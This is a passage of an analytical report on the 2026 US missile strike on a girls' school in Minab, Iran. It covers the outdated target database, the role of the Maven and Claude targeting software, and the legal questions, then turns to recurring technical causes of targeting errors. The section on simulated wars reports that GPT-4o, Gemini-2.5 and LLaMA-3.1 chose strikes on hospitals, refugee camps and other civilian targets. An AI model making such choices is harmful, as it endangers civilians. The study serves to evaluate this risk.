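Airwars counts at least two missiles on the school and the adjoining pharmacy, while an Iranian education official said there were three. Just Security asks whether anyone in the US military reassessed the target after the first hit. Most likely nobody could have, because the second missile must have been in the air when the first one landed. Witnesses said the first two explosions were between a few seconds and a minute apart, and a Tomahawk takes many minutes to fly in from a ship.

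The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, and the investigative group Bellingcat located a video of another Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door. Neither Iran nor Israel is known to have Tomahawks.

The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* concludes from the initial investigations that the school was the direct target of a precision strike, and a person familiar with the strike told the Post that the building was an approved target. The attackers therefore misidentified the building, rather than hitting it with a stray missile meant for the base. A stray missile was a possibility because the base was also under attack that morning. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* counted signs of at least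 seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, and NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* (2026) found that a health clinic was among the damaged buildings.

### How many people died

Iranian authorities first told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, a figure that Human Rights Watch (2026) cites. State media soon began reporting 168 deaths. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives the state media figure as 168 children and 14 adults, 182 in all, but other outlets treat 168 as the total.

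| Source | Deaths | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, March | at least 175 | "scores" of civilians |
| Iranian state media | 168 | mostly children |
| Prosecutor of Minab county, 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month fetus |
| Airwars, updated in October | 157–168 | at least 123 children, all aged 13 or under |

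The two lowest figures are the best supported because they are based on named victims. Airwars researchers checked the prosecutor's list against other sources and found independent references to all but a few of the names. The UN investigators seem to have accepted the prosecutor's total. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the investigators counted at least 178 civilians killed in two strikes, 22 of them in another city, which leaves 156 for Minab.

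The higher figure stayed in use for political reasons. Iran's football team arrived at the World Cup wearing pins marked "#168", two months after the prosecutor had lowered the count. Amnesty International accused the Iranian authorities of exploiting the victims' families for propaganda, and families feared retribution if they spoke to outsiders. This made the deaths harder to document, though it does not cast doubt on them.

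### From naval compound to school

The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Satellite images show that it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. The Post's analysts dated the dividing wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth by 2017, and brightly coloured walls are visible from 2018. More walls went up around the clinic in 2022. The school had a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils, and Reuters found the school in a local business listing.

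The school kept its links to the Guard after the wall went up. Associated Press learned that it was one of more than 30 schools of the same name for families close to the Guard or other state bodies. Some pupils were the children of officers at the base, and others were local children, many of them from the Baluch minority. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said the school was on an active IRGC base. This could explain planners' interest in the area, but not why they aimed at a building full of children. Pupils are civilians whatever their parents do, and the UN investigators found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

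According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the central American target database, still coded the school building as part of the base. CENTCOM officers used this information to create the strike coordinates. Because of that code, the school would also not have appeared in a search for no-strike sites.

Some early accounts give a different explanation. One person told the Post that the Americans had identified the building as a factory. Another said an arms depot in the same area was a target, but did not know whether officials had mistaken the school for it. An Iranian news agency said the surrounding complex included a furniture and appliance workshop, which might explain the word "factory", though nobody has established a connection. If the intended target was a nearby depot, the planners confused two places, as the gunship's crew did in Kunduz. Most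 later reporting supports the simpler explanation that the planners knew which building they were aiming at but had an outdated description of it.

### Why nobody corrected the entry

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public account of what went wrong comes from leaks. They mostly agree that the site's entry in the official target database was out of date. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, reports that this tool was not connected to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. An American official gave Associated Press a similar account and said the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

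The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 Congress's auditors had warned of long-standing deficiencies. Every target has an agency that is supposed to keep its record current, but a person familiar with the process could tell the Post only that the agency responsible for this entry was probably either the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff.

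The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the target was seven years old. Its age can't fully explain the misidentification, because an image from 2019 should have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area, and the analyst noticed the change that same year. Newer images would have helped only if someone had used them to check whether the building was still military. The age was still a serious failing, because if the planners also used the imagery to estimate civilian harm and the 2015 rules on imagery still applied, it was about 14 times the maximum age allowed even with a waiver.

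Cohen reported that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that information about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school. If this is right, the strike resulted partly from a decision to ignore warnings, and not only from bad design that made it likely an analyst's note would end up in the wrong system.

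Optional vetting by intelligence agencies could still have caught the mistake. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for this vetting. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers who did not compare current satellite photographs with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the old description.

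Staff cuts may have removed another chance to find the error. Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts stopped the center's work on updating no-strike lists. Bryant also said that people in the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date when he worked there. The cuts did not cause the error, because the school had been misclassified for about nine years before them. A larger office would have been more likely to review this entry in time, but nobody can show that it would have.

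### A thousand targets on the first day

The Decoder cites earlier reports that AI suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days, and by 11 March CENTCOM's total had reached 5,500. That is about 460 a day over 12 days, slightly above Israel's average in the first five weeks of the war in Gaza. CENTCOM's total excludes the 3,400 targets that Israel had attacked in Iran by then.

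CENTCOM had used Palantir's Maven Smart System before this war, but not on this scale. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Cooper said advanced AI tools could turn work that had taken "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", and that people would always make the final decision to shoot.

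The speed of the campaign is a weaker excuse for this target than for later ones, because the US had been planning for a possible war with Iran for decades and the school was a fixed site. If an analyst needs one hour to compare an entry with a recent image, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. One person told the Post that planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks, which would have made the work harder. It is unclear whether the school was one of them, though a former senior defence official would have been surprised if the site had not been on a list already.

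Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI efforts, rejected time pressure as an excuse for a command's failure to verify its intelligence. He also blamed the military for letting targeting decline as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he could barely find people to do it. Software can produce a target list in seconds, but it does not reduce the number of entries these specialists have to check.

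### What Maven did, and what Claude did

On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. In early accounts, Semafor's sources blamed people, and officials said AI was unlikely to have played a role. These accounts were probably right that the error did not originate in software, since American records had listed the site as military long before Maven existed.

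Later press accounts of the unpublished inquiry give Maven a larger role, reporting that it recommended the site and that officers relied on it too heavily because they expected it to flag stale data. People familiar with the operation had similarly told the Post in March that Maven suggested targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance while the Pentagon was planning the campaign. Both sets of accounts can be true if a person failed to correct an entry, the software ranked it near the top of a list, and other people took that ranking as a sign that someone had checked it. Just Security warns of this danger, suggesting that AI may have given an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence".

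Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data. This is partly reasonable, because a software company can't be expected to know what is on a particular street in Minab, and the DIA and CENTCOM were responsible for the record. But a platform's designers decide how prominently it displays a record's age, and whether a user can approve a target without seeing that age.

The officers' reported expectation is hard to reconcile with CNN's account of the warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's finding that alerts to re-verify old intelligence were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. If officers saw those alerts in Maven, they can't reasonably complain that the software failed to warn them. If the alerts did not carry over from another system, the officers may have been reassured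 by seeing no warnings. The public accounts don't establish which happened, and that is the most important question in dividing the blame between the software and its users.

The Post's sources said that Anthropic's language model Claude partly powered the American version of Maven and that the combination had sped up the campaign. The Decoder attributes the 1,000 suggested targets to Claude itself. But evidence that Maven recommended the school does not show that Claude did, because a platform can pull a site and its coordinates from a database without a language model. No public account connects Claude's output to the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target.

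Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post. At the time, Anthropic was suing the Trump administration, which had called the company's limits on military use of Claude a "supply chain risk". Anthropic's lawyers cited press reports that the Pentagon had used the disputed tools in its attack on Iran. Those reports are evidence that the Pentagon valued the model, but they don't establish what it did at Minab.

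For Maven, the strike belongs at the third level of the scale, which covers strikes where a system's output led people to a particular target. The only evidence for that rating comes from unnamed people describing a secret inquiry. The strike belongs at the second level for Claude, because the model was in use during the campaign but nobody has linked its output to this target.

American forces have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map. Some targeting experts think more automation would help, such as software that compares each target with Google Maps and flags any mismatch for a person to review. That comparison might well have caught the error at this school, which had a website and a business listing. But an enemy could label a barracks as a school online, so a mismatch should prompt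 a closer look at the site rather than automatically remove it from the target list.

### Recklessness or a database error

In September 2026 the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack. According to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, the mission found that the US had been more than negligent in failing to update its databases and confirm that the building was military, and that it had attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

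Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found that the US had intentionally targeted the school building. This is true in the sense that the missiles were aimed at this building and not at its neighbour. But in the passage he quotes, the mission defines the American state of mind as recklessness and does not find that anyone knew children were inside. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than the proof a criminal court would need.

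A Just Security analysis, published while the military's inquiry was still preliminary, concluded that a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law was more realistic than a war crimes charge. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. A conviction normally requires intent and knowledge, and an officer who trusts an outdated target entry has neither. The United States has not joined the court, but many of its allies have. To prove dereliction, prosecutors would only have to show that a particular person had a duty to check the target and neglected it.

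The two bodies considered different offences and applied different standards for the attacker's state of mind. Lawfare agrees with the UN mission that sufficient recklessness can amount to a war crime. The same disagreement arose after the Kunduz strike, when the American military used the term "war crime" only for intentional acts.

The strongest support for recklessness is CNN's report, published after Just Security's analysis, that commanders bypassed warnings. But a commander who is warned that an entry is old has not been warned that the building is a school. If, for example, one in every 100 outdated entries is now a civilian site, a commander who approves 1,000 of them unchecked can expect to attack about ten civilian sites, although the risk for any single entry is only 1 percent. Whether that commander is aware of a "substantial risk" depends on whether a court considers the whole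 list or one building, and the mission's finding is more convincing if the court considers the whole list.

*Yes, the Minab school case investigation is "complex"* (2026), a post on a Duke University site, argues that critics are alleging war crimes without key facts. This is a fair reason not to name a guilty officer, since outsiders don't know who saw which alert, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the strike because the government has the missing facts and has not released them.

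The case that the US broke the duty to verify its targets is much stronger than the case for a war crime. The target was a fixed building, the planners had at least weeks, and commercial satellite images showed a playground. American legal policy makes some allowance for a reasonable belief held in good faith, but it is hard to call a belief reasonable if it depends on a description that had been wrong for ten years and that anyone could have checked online.

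The UN mission reached a similar finding about a strike the same day on a sports hall in the southern city of Lamerd, where it counted the other 22 deaths. CENTCOM denies any attack on Lamerd that day. No database error has been reported there, so the case does little to explain what happened at Minab.

### What Washington has acknowledged

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the US was responsible, according to Cohen. A preliminary inquiry pointed to outdated intelligence. Publicly, President Trump first blamed Iran. He then said he wasn't certain who was responsible and would accept the results of the Pentagon's inquiry, KTNV reported. In June he said "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, and then that he didn't think it was the US. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but suggested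 without evidence that images of the missile fragments might be "AI generated".

Cooper came closest to an official admission at a congressional hearing on 19 May. His staff had reviewed 39 reported incidents of civilian harm in Iran, and he said only the one in Minab "correlated with a US strike". When lawmakers asked him to confirm that the US was responsible, he replied that the investigation was still under way.

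An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a report in April, which CENTCOM was still holding in July. Cohen's sources said that the Pentagon had also not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. They called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. One said the Pentagon was in "damage control", because a similar DIA analysis had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites a year earlier. Another official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it was taking time because the failures went back years and involved several layers. That explanation is plausible given what has leaked, but it does not explain why CENTCOM restricted the interviews to a handful of officers. Cohen's sources pointed out that commanders still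 attacking Iran could have used the interviews to avoid another mistake.

About two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account, and Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, also said Congress had not received enough information. Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". The Pentagon had admitted its mistake in the Kabul strike after 19 days, but Airwars's entry of 8 October 2026, more than seven months after the Minab strike, still listed the American position as "under investigation" and recorded no US admission of civilian deaths.

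## Technical causes that recur

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Several technical weaknesses make such mistakes more likely, whether a person or a program examines the evidence.

### What a camera can resolve

The detail in an aerial image depends on the camera's height, its field of view and its number of pixels. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) gives a formula for the ground sampling distance (GSD), which is the width of ground that one pixel covers:

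GSD = 2 × height × tan(field of view ÷ 2) ÷ pixels across the image

A drone at 5,000 metres looks straight down through a camera with a 20-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide. The image takes in about 1,760 metres of ground from side to side and each pixel covers 92 centimetres, so a person seen from above is smaller than a pixel. When the camera zooms in to 2 degrees, each pixel covers 9 centimetres. A person's shoulders then span five or six pixels, while a rifle and a shovel both look like a line about ten pixels long and less than one pixel wide. Drones usually look at an angle, from farther away, so the real picture is coarser. Haze and turbulent air blur it further.

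Zooming in also narrows the view, in this example to 175 metres across. The missile in Kabul took about half a minute to arrive, long enough for a child jogging at 3 metres a second to reach the centre of such a view from outside it. A camera can also be too close. In a simulation for *TDBench* (2025), image-reading AI models generally became less accurate as the camera rose from 5 to 150 metres, but they recognised lorries and buses best from 15 metres, probably because only part of the vehicle fitted into the picture from lower down.

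More pixels ease the conflict between detail and coverage but don't remove it. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Gorgon Stare, an American system that used 368 cameras to produce images of 1.8 billion pixels. According to the paper, it could spot an object six inches wide from 7 kilometres up and watch a city of 10 by 10 kilometres. It could hardly have done both at once, because with 1.8 billion pixels spread over 100 square kilometres, each pixel covers a square of ground about 24 centimetres wide. At that scale a person is two pixels across, which an analyst can follow down a street but not recognise.

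At night, crews depend on thermal cameras, which record heat and show little paint or colour. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) tested YOLO11n, a widely used object detector, trained on thermal drone images. In recordings not used in training, the detector found 54.5 percent of the people, with about one false alarm for every seven images.

Venkat and Anjali also flew a drone with an ordinary colour camera over a trail to test whether software could find a person who kept still. They counted a success if the person was among the detector's 16 best guesses. When the person wore earth tones and lay in the open at 117 metres, sat by a tree at 90 or was half hidden under branches at 60, the best version of YOLO11n succeeded in no more than 7.5 percent of images. When the person wore a bright vest, it succeeded in up to 100 percent at 90 metres and 95 percent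 at 60. This was a small test with a cheap drone at one site, and they could not separate the effects of clothing, pose and height. The results are still a good reason not to assume that nobody is there when the software detects no one, especially since a civilian such as a farmer asleep under a tree is unlikely to be wearing a bright vest.

Sensors can do much better under favourable conditions. Venkat and Anjali cite an earlier experiment in which a drone combined thermal images from many positions to see through leaves. It found 38 of 42 hidden people and gave one false alert, but it flew at a height of about 35 metres and a speed of about 1 metre per second, which few armies could do over an enemy.

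### Detectors in unfamiliar places

A detector learns which patterns of pixels tend to go with a label in its training images. If the new images have a different background, season or viewing angle, the same patterns may come from a different kind of object. Nguyen and colleagues report that one detector lost half its accuracy when researchers moved it from ordinary photographs to drone images, and another lost 30 percent. Both are old designs, and training on aerial images helps, but a detector trained that way can still fail on images from a different place.

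At one mountain site, Venkat and Anjali set YOLO11n's threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm, to give one false alarm per image. At 15 other sites, the same software with the same settings gave 1.7 false alarms per image in one run and 3.1 in another. An army that tests a detector on its own training range and then sends it abroad should expect a similar increase, and it may not find out, because counting false alarms requires someone to check what was really there.

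Changing the camera height can matter even more. The version of YOLO11n that did best from 117 metres included a walking person in its top 16 predictions in 92 percent of images. From 9 metres, where the person looked much larger, the same version did so in 4 percent.

Published test results can hide these problems. Frames that a drone records a few seconds apart are almost identical, so if some go into the training set and others into the test set, the detector is tested on near-copies of images it has already seen, which can inflate its score. In one version of a well-known collection of mountain-rescue images, Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images. In a separate thermal collection, their small detector found 32.7 percent of people on the published test set, but only 12.3 percent when they kept whole recordings out of training. They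 call that comparison exploratory because the two tests also differed in other ways.

Venkat and Anjali describe an even worse result from a real search. Two other researchers, Manzini and Murphy, took a detector that had found 84 percent of people in the mountain-rescue images and ran it on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing hiker. It missed members of the search team, labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people, and produced no useful lead. These results help explain why Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 percent in poor conditions, although a civilian detector's figures can't be used to estimate a military detector's accuracy.

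People can also behave in ways the training data did not include. Crootof recounts a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines tried to get past a system trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree, and the system missed them all. The opposite error endangers civilians. An innocent activity missing from the training data may resemble a hostile one that was included, so a detector trained on many examples of mortar crews and none of well-diggers may label men carrying a pipe as a mortar crew.

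### What a correct label leaves out

A detector can correctly label every vehicle "vehicle" and every man "adult male" without establishing that anyone is a lawful target. VisDrone, one of the largest public collections for training aerial detectors, has 2.6 million marked objects in categories such as pedestrian, car and bicycle, according to Nguyen and colleagues. A model can't learn from these labels to tell a fighter from a civilian, because the people who labelled the images did not record the difference and usually could not have known it.

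A military could label people in its training images as "fighter", but the camera would still record only clothing, objects and movement. If the people labelling the footage assumed that men in a pickup near the front were fighters, the model would learn to classify men in similar pickups the same way and would give each classification a confidence score.

A label such as "adult man" can be accurate and still be a poor guide to who is a fighter. If one man in 100 in a district is a fighter, a perfect detector of adult men will mark 99 civilians for every fighter. The analysts in Uruzgan had the same problem when they counted "military-age males", a label that fit most of the men in any Afghan village.

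Labels based on contacts have a similar weakness. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* points out that belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Whether a civilian has lost protection by taking part in hostilities depends largely on what that person does. A doctor, a cousin and a moneylender may all phone a militant every week, and an accurate count of their calls does not show whether any of them fights.

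### Old records and wrong coordinates

Some mistakes are in the data before any detector runs. A program working from outdated records can correctly look up a building, calculate its position and match it with a missile, and still send the missile to a school. American records still listed the school at Minab as part of a naval base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school stood less than 100 yards from the base.

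A target database that isn't updated can accumulate many errors even if few sites change use each year. Suppose one military site in 200 passes into civilian use each year. After ten years without updates, about 5 percent of the entries will be wrong, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.049. A planner who draws 1,000 targets from the database would then have about 49 civilian sites on the list. These figures are illustrative, because no military has published how often its target records turn out to be wrong.

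Better software does not correct this kind of error unless it has other information to compare with the record. Crootof argues that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and more widely, and that it adds "a dash of tech-powered overconfidence". Part of this overconfidence comes from precise coordinates. Six decimal places show only where a building is, but they make the whole record look like careful work, even when the label "barracks" is ten years old.

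Coordinates can also be wrong. An error of one in the third decimal place of a latitude moves the aimpoint by about 111 metres, more than the distance between the Minab school and the base. Software that checks only whether the numbers are a valid position will accept either location. In Kunduz, the gunship's crew replaced the correct target location with the hospital's, and the aircraft's equipment could then aim accurately at the hospital.

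A useful safeguard is to compare the coordinates with an independent description of the place. If the target folder describes a walled compound with a gate on the south side, but a new image shows an open field or a gate on the north side, someone should have to explain the difference before the attack continues.

### Sources that share an origin

A second report that agrees with the first adds evidence only if it could have been wrong independently. If two methods each mistakenly flag 5 percent of civilians and their errors are unrelated, both will flag the same civilian in one of every 400 cases. If both methods instead make their errors because they rely on the same incorrect phone numbers, they will flag the same civilians, and the combined error rate will remain 5 percent.

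Several pieces of evidence can depend on the same claim without anyone noticing. For example, an informant with a grudge might give an intelligence agency his neighbour's number. The agency adds the number to a watch list, and a program that scores phones by their links to listed numbers then gives the neighbour's brother a high score. A drone crew follows the brother and reports that he often visits a suspected militant, who is the neighbour. The brother's file now contains a human source, phone data and video, all of which depend on the informant's claim. In the Kabul strike, too, much of the evidence against Ahmadi depended on a single belief about the compound where he first stopped.

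Running a second program over the same picture is a weaker check than it seems. Venkat and Anjali had a second, smaller model re-examine the 16 most promising patches that the first model, YOLO11n, had picked out in each image. At the stricter of two settings, the share of people found rose from 44.9 to 53.7 percent, a clear improvement. The average number of false alarms per image fell from 0.86 to 0.64, but it fell at only six of the 15 sites, and the change could have been due to chance. If one model misclassifies a rock as a person, another may well do the same. A different kind of sensor, or someone who knows the place, is more likely to reveal the mistake.

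Software that combines sources could help by recording where each report came from and counting reports with a common origin only once. Agencies would have to share the origins of their information, which they often guard closely even from each other.

### Why most alarms can be false when targets are rare

An accurate system can still be wrong about most of the people it flags when the base rate, the share of real targets among everyone it examines, is low. Even a small error rate among the many civilians can then produce more false alarms than there are real targets.

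Take 10,000 people, of whom 1 percent are real targets. The system detects 90 percent of targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilians.

- Of the 100 targets, it flags 90.
- Of the 9,900 civilians, it flags 495.
- It has flagged 585 people in all, and 90 ÷ 585 is about 15 percent.

So about 85 percent of the people it flags are civilians. The general formula replaces the head counts with rates:

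share of flagged people who are real targets = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The numerator is the share of the population that the system flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share it flags by mistake. The same system gives very different results when only the base rate changes.

| Base rate | Flagged people who are real targets | Civilians flagged per real target flagged |
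|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 67% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 56 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 556 |

A manufacturer that tests the system on equal numbers of soldiers and civilians can truthfully report that 95 percent of its alarms are correct. If an army then uses it in a city where one person in 1,000 is a fighter, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms will be correct.

If 1 percent of the cases screened are real targets and the system wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 percent increases the share of correct alarms only from 15 to 17 percent. To make 90 percent of alarms correct with detection still at 90 percent, developers would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.1 percent. A second check with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms from 15 to 77 percent if its mistakes were unrelated to the first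 system's, but would leave it at 15 percent if it merely repeated the first result.

The same arithmetic applies outside war. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) cites an estimate that screening air passengers' records in the European Union with 99.9 percent accuracy would wrongly flag 500,000 passengers a year. Those passengers may be questioned at the airport, but a person wrongly placed on a target list may have no chance to correct the mistake.

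The formula does not apply to every published error rate. The 10 percent reported for Lavender was a share of the people it had marked, so treating it as a false-positive rate for the whole of Gaza would greatly exaggerate the number of mistakes. The formula also gives the share of alarms that are false before anyone reviews them. Careful analysts can remove many false alarms if they have time and evidence the system did not use.

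### SKYNET and the journalist Ahmad Zaidan

The US National Security Agency (NSA) ran a programme called SKYNET, which tried to find al-Qaeda couriers by searching Pakistani phone records for people who behaved like known couriers. The Intercept (2015) published slides about the programme leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

According to the NSA's slides *SKYNET* (2012), the agency scanned about 55 million "selectors", identifiers such as phone numbers, and measured 80 features of each phone user's calls and travel. A related presentation that The Intercept described mentions overnight trips, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and phones that only received calls. The best-performing method was a random forest, which builds many decision trees from the data and combines their votes.

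The NSA had only seven known courier phones. It trained the software on six of them and a sample of 100,000 other phones, tested whether the software could find the seventh, and repeated this for each courier. At a threshold where the software missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the other phones. Analysts then added phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" to the training data, and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent.

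*Forecasting in Light of Big Data* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2017) notes that the lower rate would be excellent for a spam filter. The higher rate would be too. Applied to 55 million phones, though, a false-alarm rate of 0.18 percent produces 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008 percent produces 4,400. The number of real couriers is unknown, but if they had 1,000 phones, the software would find 500. About 0.5 percent of flagged phones would belong to couriers at the higher false-alarm rate, and about 10 percent at the lower one. If couriers had only 100 phones, about 1 percent of flagged phones would be theirs even at the lower rate.

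Hosni and Vulpiani treat the 99,000 as people whom the programme may have wrongly labelled terrorists. The slides don't establish this, because one person can have several phones, and the NSA also ranked phones by score and looked at the top 100 and top 500. If analysts examined only the top of the list, they did not have tens of thousands of suspects. The calculation shows what the published error rates would have meant if the NSA had acted on every alarm.

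Critics also doubted the error rates, and the data scientist Patrick Ball was among the strongest, according to Just Security. They mainly objected that the agency had far too few known couriers to train and test the software properly. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* (Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci, 2020) explains that with few real cases and many features, software tends to pick up accidental patterns, so it does well on the training data and badly on everyone else.

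Seven couriers are a small sample, even with the reasonable precaution of holding back one at a time. A miss rate of half means that the software found three or four of the seven, and chance alone could put its true detection rate anywhere from about 10 to 90 percent. If the seven men also worked for the same network and travelled the same roads, data on the other six would have closely matched data on the one held back, much as drone frames taken seconds apart match each other. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* called the programme's results "incomplete at best".

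The NSA mentions 100,000 random phones in training and 100,000 in testing, but does not make clear whether they were the same phones. If they were, the software had already learned that those phones were innocent, and its false-alarm rate would be higher among the other 55 million. Even if they were different, a rate of 0.008 percent represents only eight false alarms among 100,000 phones.

The NSA's other evidence was partly circular. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under surveillance, while a random selection would have included fewer than one. The NSA took this as a sign that it was "on the right track". The overlap does show that the software picked out some phones that analysts also considered suspicious. But the agency had trained the software on phone numbers from its own reports, so the scores and the choice of surveillance targets could reflect the same suspicions.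 According to The Intercept, the surveillance targets near the top also included members of Pakistan's spy agency.

Ahmad Zaidan, the head of Al Jazeera's Islamabad office, had the highest score among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. His slide described him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. His job, which had included interviewing Osama bin Laden and receiving his recorded messages, required him to travel and make contacts much as a courier would. The software may have measured his behaviour correctly, but none of its 80 features could show that he was gathering news.

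The suspicion against Ahmad Zaidan probably predated his SKYNET score. The NSA's slide about him included a terrorist watch-list number, which led The Intercept to conclude that the government had apparently listed him before the software scored him. The high score and the watch-list entry may therefore have looked like two independent pieces of evidence when both came from his contacts as a reporter. The NSA declined to explain the score or the listing.

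No public evidence ties a particular strike to SKYNET. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations rather than what people say. His remark confirms that such data played a part in strikes, but he did not mention SKYNET. Just Security thought the programme was unlikely to have chosen targets by itself, and that people more likely used such analysis as one of several sources.

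Zaidan sued the US government, arguing that his place in SKYNET had put him on a list of people to be killed. In 2018 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his part of the case (*Zaidan v. Trump*), noting that he had not alleged that the United States had attacked even one person on the SKYNET list. The court considered only his allegations, before either side had to produce evidence, so the ruling does not prove that SKYNET never contributed to a strike.

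### Language models in simulated wars

Armed forces want large language models to suggest plans as well as sort data. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose targets.

Each simulation had six fictional countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns, with the same model playing all six. On every turn, each country chose three actions from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Five of the actions on the menu were strikes on purely civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

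All three models attacked civilian targets, with "breach rates" from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. These percentages match 5 and 20 out of 30, so they are probably the share of simulations with at least one such strike. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The average estimated civilian toll of the models' strikes on civilian or dual-use targets, such as railway stations, rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Drinkall based the toll estimates on a few historical attacks and intended them only for comparisons.

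In each simulation, six countries take three actions on each of 14 turns, for a total of 252 choices. Even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in only about 1.4 percent of them. Choosing at random would have produced 42 such strikes per simulation, so the models were clearly avoiding these targets most of the time. But proposing to bomb a refugee camp even once in an exercise would normally disqualify a staff officer from planning another exercise.

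The experiment differs greatly from any system in use. It had no sensors, intelligence files or commander who could reject a suggestion, and newer models have since replaced the three it tested. Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how models adapted for military use would behave. The models also had nothing to misidentify, because the menu labeled which target was a hospital, so the benchmark measures whether a model will knowingly choose a protected target. A test of misidentification would give the model a file in which an old record lists a building as a barracks and a new photograph shows a playground, and check whether the model points out the conflict.

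## Human and procedural causes that recur

People approved almost every strike described so far, including those in which software may have found the target. A blurred image or an outdated record leads to an attack only if someone believes it and nobody stops them. Two biases make people more likely to believe such evidence, and weak procedures reduce the chance that anyone will object.

### Confirmation bias and automation bias

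Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The analysts in Kabul thought they were following a bomber, so they mistook containers of water for explosives.

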